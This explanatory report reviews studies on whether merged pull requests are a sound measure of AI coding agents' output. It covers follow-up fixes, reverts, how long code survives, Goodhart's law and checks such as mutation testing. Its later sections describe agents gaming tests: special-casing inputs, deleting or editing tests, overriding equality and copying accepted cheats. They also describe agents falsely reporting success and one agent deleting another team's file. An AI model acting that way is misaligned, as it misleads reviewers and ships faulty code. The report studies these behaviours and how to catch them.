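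Only 48 warnings were about likely bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of those in its most severe class. In 23 cases, the new code called a function with the wrong number of arguments. Python normally stops with an error when it reaches such a call, so if the warnings are correct, a test that ran the line would have caught the mistake, even without an assertion. These bugs are therefore good evidence that projects merged some fixes without running all the new code.

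The study included no rejected changes, so it doesn't show whether a merge is a useful sign of quality. If rejected fixes had produced warnings twice as often as accepted ones, a merge would still be quite informative. The study also had no human comparison, so it doesn't show that agents' fixes are worse than people's.

### Follow-up fixes

A follow-up fix is more direct evidence of a fault than a warning is. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for such fixes after 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones. The pull requests came from AIDev's projects with at least 500 stars, and most dated from the first seven months of 2025.

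They first searched for possible fixes. A later pull request qualified if the same project merged it within 30 days, AIDev classified it as a fix, and it edited at least one of the same files, not counting files such as changelogs that almost every change edits. If the shop merged its discount function on Monday and a fix to the same file on Thursday, the fix would qualify even if it repaired a much older problem.

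To remove such coincidences, they used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether each possible fix repaired something that the earlier pull request had introduced. In a check of 100 new pairs, a human reviewer agreed with 90% of those the model had labelled as real fixes. The comparison below covers merges from the same period:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests followed for 30 days | 2,012 | 4,063 |
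| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). People's merges also needed fixes, and the difference was only slightly more than one extra fix per 100 merges.

Part of that difference may come from the size of the changes. The comparison adjusts for the project but not for how much each pull request changed. A large pull request is likely to contain more faults. It also touches more files, so a later fix is more likely to overlap with it. If agents' pull requests were larger in these projects, as they were in Milanese and colleagues' Java data, they would need more fixes even if each line was equally good.

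The rates are probably too low for both groups because the search misses repairs made in another file, after 30 days, or in a pull request with a different main purpose. It also misses faults that nobody has found yet.

Changes that were difficult to make seem to need more repairs afterward. Among agent merges in the same project that touched similar numbers of files, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. A team deciding which merges to recheck could start with those that had the most commits.

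#### How a repair adds to the count

As in the model of escaped faults, each repair usually adds another merge to the count. Of all the agent merges that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could follow for 30 days, 4.5% had at least one verified fix, so 100 merged changes would produce a count of roughly 105. The same happens with human work, but somewhat less often.

An extra five merges per 100 is far too few to explain a company's 67% rise. Even if every possible fix were real, about 23% of agents' merges would have a fix, compared with about 15% of people's in the period when both were measured. The model's figure of 16 escaped faults per 100 changes with agents is between the rates of verified and possible fixes.

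The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merges, while people opened 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. The same-agent share was 95% for Copilot and 59% for Codex. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human merges. A tally by author would therefore often credit an agent with both the faulty change and its repair. But someone other than the pull request's author may have noticed the problem. For example, a person could have spent an afternoon tracing a wrong price to its cause and then asked the agent to change one line.

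### Why reverts miss most faults

A revert, which undoes an earlier change, looks like an ideal sign of failure because somebody decided the project was better off without the code. If the revert is itself a merged pull request, the count rises by two while the code ends up unchanged.

However, developers can usually deal with a fault without reverting the change. If the discount function rounds prices wrongly, correcting one line is easier than removing the function, especially once other code depends on it. Somebody may also rewrite the function without mentioning a revert. And some failures give nobody a reason to act, such as the merged fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* that didn't make the program faster.

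A few reverts have nothing to do with faults. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, chose not to use reverts as a main outcome because signals like these can also come from a redesign or reorganising the code. Still, counting reverts seems far more likely to underestimate faults than to overestimate them, at least when researchers can match each revert to the change it undid.

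That matching greatly affects the revert rate. Hua's rate was 0.3% within 30 days. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 90-day rates of 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people, with the other three agents close to the human rate. Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and looked for later commits to it with messages that suggested a revert. In a busy file, such a commit may well have undone somebody else's change, so these rates are probably much higher than the share of pull requests that were actually undone.

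Codex's low rate may also reflect its projects more than its code. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but at least 8,000 of Codex's 17,756 pull requests came from other repositories. If those repositories were less active, their files would have had fewer later commits of any kind, including reverts. Kraishan's finding that agents differ from each other more than they differ from people is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that Codex writes code half as likely to fail.

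### Why later edits overcount faults

Researchers can catch silent rewrites by following every added line until somebody changes or deletes it. But this overcounts failures, because people constantly edit code that works. If the shop decides to accept gift cards, a developer may have to change several lines of a good discount function.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in AIDev and classified 5,303 later commits that modified them. After correcting for classification errors, it estimates that about 24% of these commits fixed a defect, whether the original code came from agents or from people. Counting every later edit as a repair would therefore overstate the number of repairs about fourfold.

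Classifying edits by keywords is unreliable too. One commit only restyled 128 lines of Devin's code, but a keyword rule labelled it a repair because its message began with "fix:". Across 618 commits, keyword rules agreed only modestly with human judgements, while three language models agreed with the human judgements about as well as two people agreed with each other.

#### Whether agents' code lasts

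Studies of how long code lasts usually report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which still-unmodified lines in two groups are modified. Here, a ratio above 1 means agents' lines are modified sooner than human-written ones, and a ratio below 1 means agents' lines last longer.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found a ratio of 1.11 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). An earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), found a ratio of 0.83 within the same repositories (interval 0.75 to 0.93).

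The second result depends on giving each pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with an invented project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever changes. The share of code modified is 91% when counted by line but only 1% when averaged by pull request. When Rahman and colleagues gave each line equal weight instead, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

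In their newer study, Rahman and colleagues tried 88 combinations of such choices. Half concerned agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot. In 24 of those 44 analyses, agents' code lasted longer than people's. In 19 there was no significant difference, and in one the agents' code was modified sooner. For Devin, there was no significant difference in 40 of 44 analyses. But only 31 of the repositories had code from both Devin and people, so a comparison within projects would have missed any difference smaller than about threefold.

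This is decent evidence against the idea that agents' code is disposable. It's weaker evidence that the code is good, because lines can also survive when nobody uses them or understands them well enough to change them.

#### More repairs among the edits

Xia and Miller found a clearer difference when they counted only corrective edits. Agent-written lines received these at a 49% higher rate than human-written lines did (interval 5% to 112%). Six months after merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

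This fits the higher rate of follow-up fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. But when Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the ratio for corrective edits was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither result was statistically significant. Xia and Miller had more recent data, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on 100 commits. Agents' code therefore probably needed somewhat more repair than people's, but the size of the difference is very uncertain and may have changed with newer models.

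The studies seem to disagree about who later changes agents' code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the later modifications, whereas in *Who Finishes the Job?* agents opened most of the verified fixes. Much of the difference is probably because the first figure includes every kind of edit over at least five months, while the second covers only repairs within 30 days. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made just under half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines.

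Some of the repair work may appear only after agents have written much of a project. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of the code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was similar for commits made by people, so agents weren't making all the extra fixes. Other changes in the projects might explain the increase. Fast growth, for example, would create both more agent code and more bugs.

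Projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review tended to modify agents' code sooner, relative to their human code. Each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a relative modification rate about 6% higher. Review may catch problems before they reach the main branch, but the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined jointly explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

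One of the six was the share of changed files that were tests. Xia and Miller expected a higher share to go with less later work on agents' code, and they describe the result as being in that direction. But the estimate in their table is 1.90, which would mean more later work in projects that changed more test files, unless they reversed the scale. The interval runs from 0.85 to 4.26, so the data are compatible with tests making no difference.

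## How people and agents game merge counts and tests

Researchers have tracked whether merged pull requests later needed repairs, but as far as anyone knows, the developers they studied had no particular reason to inflate their counts. Developers who are given a target for merged pull requests do have a reason. If the target also requires passing tests, they have a reason to tamper with the tests too.

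### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Past data had shown a fairly stable relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money in the economy. Officials hoped to use it to control the money supply, but the relationship broke down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his conclusion that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

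The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. For example, a company gains nothing from extra merges if they are all harmless trivia, but it may end up worse off if a few of them corrupt customers' orders.

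Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind the law, and most of them can operate without anyone cheating.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Suppose a developer's monthly merge count equals useful output plus luck, such as a run of easy tasks. Useful output averages 10 ordinary changes and luck averages zero, each with a standard deviation of 3. Half of the variation in counts is then luck, so a developer with 16 merges, six above the average, has probably produced only about 13 changes' worth of work. A company that gives bonuses for the highest counts will partly be rewarding luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest Goodhart mechanism to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Bayes' rule gives the estimate of 13 here, but the company would have to know how noisy its count is to use it.

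In extremal Goodhart, the measure reaches values so unusual that the old relationship no longer applies. A company whose developers merged two or three pull requests a week for years may have learned that the busier ones delivered more, but that is little evidence about someone who merges 100 a week. If a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing each change, six changes a day take two hours and 60 take 20 hours, so at 60 a day the reviews have to become shorter or stop.

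Causal Goodhart arises when a company changes the count without changing whatever made it informative. For example, clear task descriptions may help teams both merge more pull requests and ship better products. If management orders every team to merge at least five pull requests a week, the counts will rise but the task descriptions will be no clearer.

Adversarial Goodhart requires people whose aims differ from the company's. Manheim and Garrabrant tell a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the reward. Similarly, a developer who earns a bonus per merge could collect one for a careless change and another for repairing it.

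### How developers can raise the count

The simplest way to inflate a merge count is to split one change into several. This is hard to tell from good practice, because small changes are easier to review. The 2026 essay *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* argues that developers make more and smaller commits when they know somebody is tracking them, and split tickets when tickets are counted. It cites the programmer Kent Beck for this but doesn't describe a particular company where it happened.

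Trivial changes used to take enough effort to discourage people from making very many. Fixing 50 spelling mistakes in 50 separate pull requests, at ten minutes each, would have taken a full working day. A developer can now have an agent do it with a one-sentence request. Many projects let developers merge their own work without approval. Where a project requires approval from another account, two colleagues can agree to approve each other's work unread. This is hard to detect, because the record looks the same as that of a careful approval, and members of small teams often approve each other's work for honest reasons.

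The most direct recent account of gaming is Thoughtworks' *Coding throughput as a measure of productivity* (April 2026), an entry in the software consultancy's regular guide to tools and techniques. It accepts that AI assistants bring real productivity gains but warns against judging them by lines of code or pull requests alone. It describes engineers opening pull requests full of AI output they had barely checked, which led to repeated exchanges with reviewers and slower delivery.

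The November update covered targets for AI use, such as the percentage of code that AI writes or the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) that a developer uses. Thoughtworks reports seeing developers "generating AI busywork simply to hit these targets". These targets are even easier to meet than a merge target. A developer can use up tokens by giving an agent a pointless task and discarding the result, or accept a single line from Claude Code so that Anthropic's dashboard counts the pull request.

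Thoughtworks names no companies and gives no numbers, so its account shows that gaming happens but not how often. There seem to be no good estimates of its frequency. The best indirect evidence is that pull requests got larger at DX's companies and did not change significantly in size in Sarkar's study, which makes widespread splitting unlikely there. This is weaker evidence about firms with an explicit target, such as the one whose chief technology officer wanted to double merged pull requests per engineer.

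### Counts that rise without gaming

A merge count can also lose value because code has become cheap, even if everyone is honest. West (2026), in *The Code-Generation Percentage Your Org Shouldn't Be Measuring*, summarises data from about 22,000 developers, collected over two years by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Faros compared high with low AI use within the same organisations:

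| Outcome | Change with high AI use |
|---|---|
| Completed tasks that involved code | +210% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Bugs per pull request | +54% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% |

These numbers can arise without anyone gaming them if developers finish more code, the review queue grows, and some changes are merged unread because everyone is busy. The increase in unreviewed merges is less alarming if it refers to their number rather than their share. Completed tasks roughly tripled, so the share could even have fallen. The growth in bugs per pull request is harder to dismiss, though pull requests that are 50% larger would be expected to contain more bugs.

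A company can look for signs of deliberate gaming in the timing and spread of its merge counts. If it asks for 20 merges a month, and many developers finish on 20 or 21 but hardly any on 18 or 19, some of them are probably adjusting their work to the target. If code had only become easier to produce, counts would rise without such a gap. The distinction matters because abolishing the target should stop the gaming but will do nothing about drift.

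### When merges count only if the tests pass

Counting only merges whose tests pass improves on a raw merge count because it excludes changes that visibly break something. But a developer or agent can pass the tests either by making the code work or by making the tests easier to satisfy. If the honest repair takes three hours and loosening an assertion takes a minute, the rule still counts both equally.

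Suppose the shop tests its discount function with only two cases: 25% off 80 must give 60, and 0% off 80 must give 80. This version passes:

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    if price == 80 and percent == 25:
        return 60
    return price
```

Writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer is called special-casing. With the special-cased function here, a customer with a 25% discount on an article that costs 100 would pay the full 100, even though the tests reach 100% line coverage. Mutation testing may not reveal the error either. Reversing either of the function's comparisons, replacing its "and" with "or", or changing either returned value makes at least one test fail, so the tests catch all of those mutants even though the original function is wrong. A further test with a different price would expose the error, as long as whoever wrote the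 function couldn't see that test and add another special case.

Agents are well placed to take such shortcuts because they can usually read the tests, edit them and run them repeatedly. The pressure to do so may also start before any company sets a target. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that AI developers often base training rewards on results in a workspace the agent controls.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six leading models in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared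 with 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Agents in an ordinary repository also read earlier code, so one merged shortcut could lead to others, although Vaid's experiments didn't test real projects.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Whether an agent passed a test honestly is usually hard to tell. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making it impossible to pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. In "one-off" tasks, one expected answer is wrong, and in "conflicting" tasks, the tests require two different answers for the same input. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as cheating.

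Suppose the shop's tests wrongly expect 65 for 25% off 80, or demand both 60 and 65. Zhong and colleagues found four ways in which agents passed such tests:

| Method | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Changing the tests | Delete the assertion that expects 65 |
| Special-casing | Return 65 if the price is 80 and the discount is 25% |
| Redefining comparison | Return an object that Python treats as equal to any number |
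| Keeping a record of calls | Return 60 the first time and 65 the second |

OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly changed the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of the drop in scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still special-case the test inputs. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for a person reduced its cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54%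 to 9%.

#### Newer models

Two studies from late 2026 applied the idea to newer models. Ghosh used the benchmark's puzzles. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 simple tasks, such as recognising a palindrome. Each task had four correct tests and one that contradicted the instructions.

| Model | Ozer and Nti | Ghosh, one-off puzzles | Ghosh, all impossible puzzles |
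|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 43% | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Part of the gap between the figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes from which puzzles are counted. No model in Ghosh's study passed a conflicting puzzle, so including those puzzles halves the rate from 43% to 21.7%. The rest of the gap may come from the wording of the instructions or the difficulty of the tasks. A wrong test for a palindrome is obvious, but an agent working on a harder puzzle may be less sure whether the test is wrong or it has misread the task. A model's cheating rate therefore means little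 unless it is reported with the instructions, the tasks and the puzzles counted.

Ozer and Nti told agents that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed, which is close to a company's rule for counting merges. They then ran 280 more episodes with the same rule, but also told the agents that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in these episodes, so the acceptance rule evidently didn't make cheating inevitable. A team can add a similar instruction with almost no effort.

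An agent's report on its work matters to anyone deciding whether to merge. Of 467 cheating episodes in Ozer and Nti's study, only 142 ended with a report that clearly explained the conflict. Kimi K3 gave such a report in 70 of 83 cases and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. Many of the other reports mentioned only that all tests passed, which was true but misleading. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet and Opus never reported their special cases unprompted. When Ghosh asked for a final report, however, the three Claude models disclosed all 55 of their cheats.

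These rates describe what agents do when they can't succeed honestly. In ordinary projects, most tests can be passed, and correcting a wrong test is often the right thing to do. The benchmark counts such corrections as cheating because its instructions forbid them.

### Shortcuts on ordinary tasks

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on tasks that can be done honestly. It scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

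In one of Faisal's examples, which didn't involve tests, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker is therefore better evidence that models differ enormously in how often they take shortcuts than of how often any of them would tamper with a company's tests. A company's merge count could change just because it switched to a model that takes more or fewer shortcuts.

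METR (2026) showed how badly undetected cheating can distort a measurement in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable. In a merge count, a change that passed through an unnoticed shortcut counts as much as any other.

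#### False reports of success in real sessions

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from the public SWE-chat dataset and the rest from Transluce's staff. A language model judged whether the agent had "oversold" its work, meaning its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work was more complete or better checked than the evidence supported.

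In one session, an agent was updating integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It deleted a failing test that it hadn't managed to convert, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. A developer who relied on that summary would have merged the change without knowing that a test was gone.

Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce. The often-quoted figure of about 2% therefore applies to the public data, and the combined rate is about 1.1%. The two groups used agents for different work, so the gap doesn't show that Transluce's staff knew how to prevent the problem.

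The true rate could well be higher. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and a second model challenged every severe verdict to remove false alarms. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also acknowledges that omissions are hard to detect and that, without the full code, it was sometimes impossible to tell how much a skipped test mattered. However, many sessions never lead to a merge, and a user may notice a false report before accepting anything, so the figure isn't the share of merged pull requests with a hidden problem.

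Deleting or loosening tests can also be legitimate, since a test for a feature that no longer exists should go.

### Why a count can stay informative

Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines written, which removes the most obvious reason to pad their code. Developers may still want to look productive on a dashboard, but a bonus would be a stronger motive. The policy does less to prevent shortcuts by agents, because an agent may write code that handles only the cases a test checks, whether or not its user's pay depends on the merge.

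Reviewers catch some of the rest. A deleted test appears in the diff, and a function that contains the exact numbers from a test looks suspicious. METR's maintainers also noticed many faults that tests had missed. But review helps only when someone reads the change, and a special case is much easier to find in four lines than in a thousand. Asking the agent what it did to make the tests pass takes little effort and may expose more cases, judging by the admissions in Ghosh's study.

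Rejecting a shortcut doesn't necessarily stop other agents from copying it. Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and that 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If a project leaves rejected attempts where other agents can read them, those agents may copy them.

The best defence of merge counts is that Goodhart's law applies to measures that people are under pressure to improve. Microsoft's developers had no known reason to inflate their pull request counts during the Copilot trial, so gaming is an unlikely explanation for the rise that Cui and colleagues found there. Even without gaming, noise and code that is easier to produce can make the count misleading, but a company that calculates it from old records and never announced it as a goal at least knows that its developers weren't trying to raise it.

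## Measures that combine merges with tests and later outcomes

Even when nobody tries to inflate it, a merge count includes changes that no test exercised and changes that soon needed repair. A company can correct for this by counting only merges that meet further conditions, or by reporting other outcomes alongside the count.

### A minimum diff coverage

The easiest condition to add is a minimum diff coverage. A merge then counts only if tests run at least, say, 80% of the lines it adds. A team whose CI already runs the tests only needs to add a coverage tool. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), Google shows its reviewers nearly the same figure, which it calls delta coverage.

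The choice of coverage threshold is arbitrary but may not matter much. In Dipongkor and colleagues' data, coverage from existing tests clustered at 0% and 100%, so thresholds of 60% and 80% would accept many of the same changes.

A change can still meet the coverage threshold with poor tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when language models wrote tests from correct code, coverage correlated at least moderately with catching bugs, but only weakly when they wrote tests from buggy code. A team deciding whether to trust new code doesn't yet know if the code is correct, so it can't assume the stronger correlation applies.

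A developer or agent can meet the threshold with tests that contain no assertions. The rule also does not account for deleted tests, because it applies only to new lines. Dipongkor and colleagues examined Java pull requests in which agents changed tests without raising coverage, excluding pull requests that existing tests already covered fully. Agents deleted 82 tests and added 31 in the pull requests examined.

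### Mutation testing on changed lines

Mutation testing plants faults in code to check whether the tests that run that code fail. Doing this throughout a huge codebase takes too long, so Google plants faults only in changed lines that tests run, at most one per line. During code review, the author and reviewers see some of the faults that no test caught, and a reviewer can click to ask for a better test. More than 24,000 developers had used the system by 2021.

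At first, developers at Google judged only 15% of the mutants they saw to be useful. One useless kind changed the starting capacity of a list from 64 to 16, which a test could detect but shouldn't. Google used six years of feedback to suppress such mutants, and the useful share rose to 89%. A smaller company would start without that feedback, so its developers would probably have to dismiss many useless mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) argues that language models can help if they are given the existing tests and generate mutants that target the gaps. Each mutant then costs more to generate, but each useful one can cost less once reviewers' time is included.

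The best evidence that mutation testing works is *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), a study of almost 15 million mutants at Google. As developers saw mutants in a file more often, they changed more tests along with it, and fewer later mutants survived. Files with only coverage reports showed no such increase in testing. Projects chose whether to join, so developers on those that did may already have cared more about tests.

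Petrović and colleagues also examined 1,502 past high-priority bugs. For 70% of them, mutation testing on the buggy code would have produced a mutant that the existing tests missed but the test added with the fix later caught. The existing tests already ran the mutated lines, so a coverage report wouldn't have flagged them. But a developer might have ignored the mutant, and the other 30% of bugs had no matching mutant. In a sample of 50 of those, 23 were of a kind that no obvious mutation resembles, such as subtle configuration errors.

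Meta uses planted faults, called mutants, to create new tests. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes an early trial in which the system showed developers mutants during review, as Google does, but learned semi-automatically which faults were worth planting. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, by Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), describes a later system in which a language model plants faults that resemble past privacy bugs, then writes tests that catch them. Engineers on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. A rule based only on line coverage would have discarded 277 of the 571 tests the system produced, although each caught a fault that existing tests had missed.

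Google shows developers individual mutants instead of a score, partly because a score doesn't tell them what to fix. A company that wanted to use mutation scores to decide which merges count would have to choose a minimum score. But Leith points out that mutation scores have no validated absolute scale, so nobody knows what share of real bugs a score of 70% corresponds to.

A check that takes less work is to undo the code change, keep its new tests, and require at least one of them to fail. Most of the performance fixes rerun in *Merged, Not Measured* would have failed this check, because their tests also passed on the old code. The check doesn't suit refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, so the tests should pass before and after.

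People can game a mutation score by writing tests that require every detail of the current code to stay the same, including details that don't matter. Such tests catch many mutants, but they also fail when somebody makes a harmless change.

### Tests from someone other than the author

A team can also require a change to pass tests that its author didn't write, and preferably can't see. An agent that writes tests after writing faulty code may treat the fault as the correct behaviour. If the shop's discount function adds 25% instead of subtracting it, the agent might write a test that expects an article priced at 80 to cost 100 after the discount, when it should cost 60. The test passes and raises coverage, but it fails when somebody later corrects the function, so the correction looks like a mistake.

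In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often tests written by a language model enforce faulty behavior. They planted faults in the code from 145 merged pull requests in three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had the model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so.

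The design made this outcome more likely, because the model revised each test until the test passed on the faulty code or the attempts ran out, and nobody checked the result. But other studies found similar problems. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026), tests written after faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. Describing the intended behaviour to the model might help only slightly, according to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026).

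Coding agents can write effective tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by three agents caught an average of 65% of planted faults, compared with 57% for human tests. The tests may not need to come from a different model than the code. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) compared tests that models had written for their own repairs with tests by other models, and found no sign that models were especially likely to miss their own errors. The test writer's ability mattered more. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote valid tests for only 30 of 73 tasks, while GPT-5.6-luna did so for 71. Whether the test writer is capable and works from the requirements, without relying on the finished code, probably matters more than whether it also wrote the code.

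Independent tests still have an advantage over agents' own tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted faults in agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of these faults, and the benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%. Only 5.2% of the faults were caught by the agents' tests alone. Both sets of tests caught only 31.2% of the faults in edits that the task hadn't required.

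The main drawback is that somebody has to write a second set of tests. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate this. When a developer submits a risky change, language models infer what it is meant to do and how it could go wrong, then generate tests that pass on the old code and might fail on the new. A failure can mean a bug or an intended change, so someone has to ask the developer. The team contacted 41 engineers about failures and confirmed eight bugs, four of which would have caused serious trouble in production. The other 33 engineers hadn't confirmed a bug, but dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. Generating so many tests takes a lot of computation, so Meta runs them overnight and only on high-risk changes.

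Tests can also easily look independent when they aren't. A colleague can ask an agent to write the tests and then approve them without reading them, and an agent with unlimited attempts at a hidden test can learn from each pass or fail.

### Survival for 30 days

A survival window counts a merge only if nobody reverts or repairs it within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The repository already has the records this requires, but matching repairs to the changes that made them necessary takes work. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, a company that didn't check each match would wrongly exclude about 18 of every 100 agent merges.

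Language models can do much of the checking. When Rahman and colleagues had three models classify why developers had modified code, all three gave the same answer for 84% of commits, and that answer matched a person's 86% of the time. When only two agreed, the majority answer was right about half the time. A team could therefore send only the disputed commits, about one in six, to a person. The models did about as well when given only the commit message as when also given the code, so a team could leave out the code to reduce the cost.

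A 30-day window delays the result, though a company can publish a provisional figure sooner. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week. Developers can keep a fix out of the count by waiting until day 31 to make it or by including it in a new feature. The measure also misses faults that nobody notices.

### Delivery measures and finished work

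DORA, a research programme at Google, measures what happens when software reaches its users. Harvey, who leads it, defines five measures in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Three concern throughput: how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach production, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. The other two concern instability:

change fail rate = deployments that need immediate repair ÷ all deployments

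deployment rework rate = unplanned deployments caused by an incident ÷ all deployments

DORA added the rework rate in 2024, after its researchers concluded that the change fail rate was partly a proxy for the amount of rework, according to Harvey (2026) in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*. To calculate either rate, a company has to link its deployments to its incidents. Harvey warns that precise data may not be worth the initial investment and suggests that teams start with a short questionnaire or a conversation.

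DORA reports that its measures predict how well organisations perform. Its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which draws on a survey from June and July 2025, found that greater AI use was associated with higher throughput, though Harvey told TechTarget that the improvement wasn't huge. Greater AI use was also associated with less stable delivery, which Google Cloud (2025) attributes to teams making more changes without strong automated tests and other controls. A survey can't establish that cause, but the explanation is plausible. Faros's data from company systems also suggest less stable delivery, with West reporting that incidents per pull request roughly tripled with high AI use. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its testing and its ability to undo bad releases after AI helped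 more than double its monthly merged changes.

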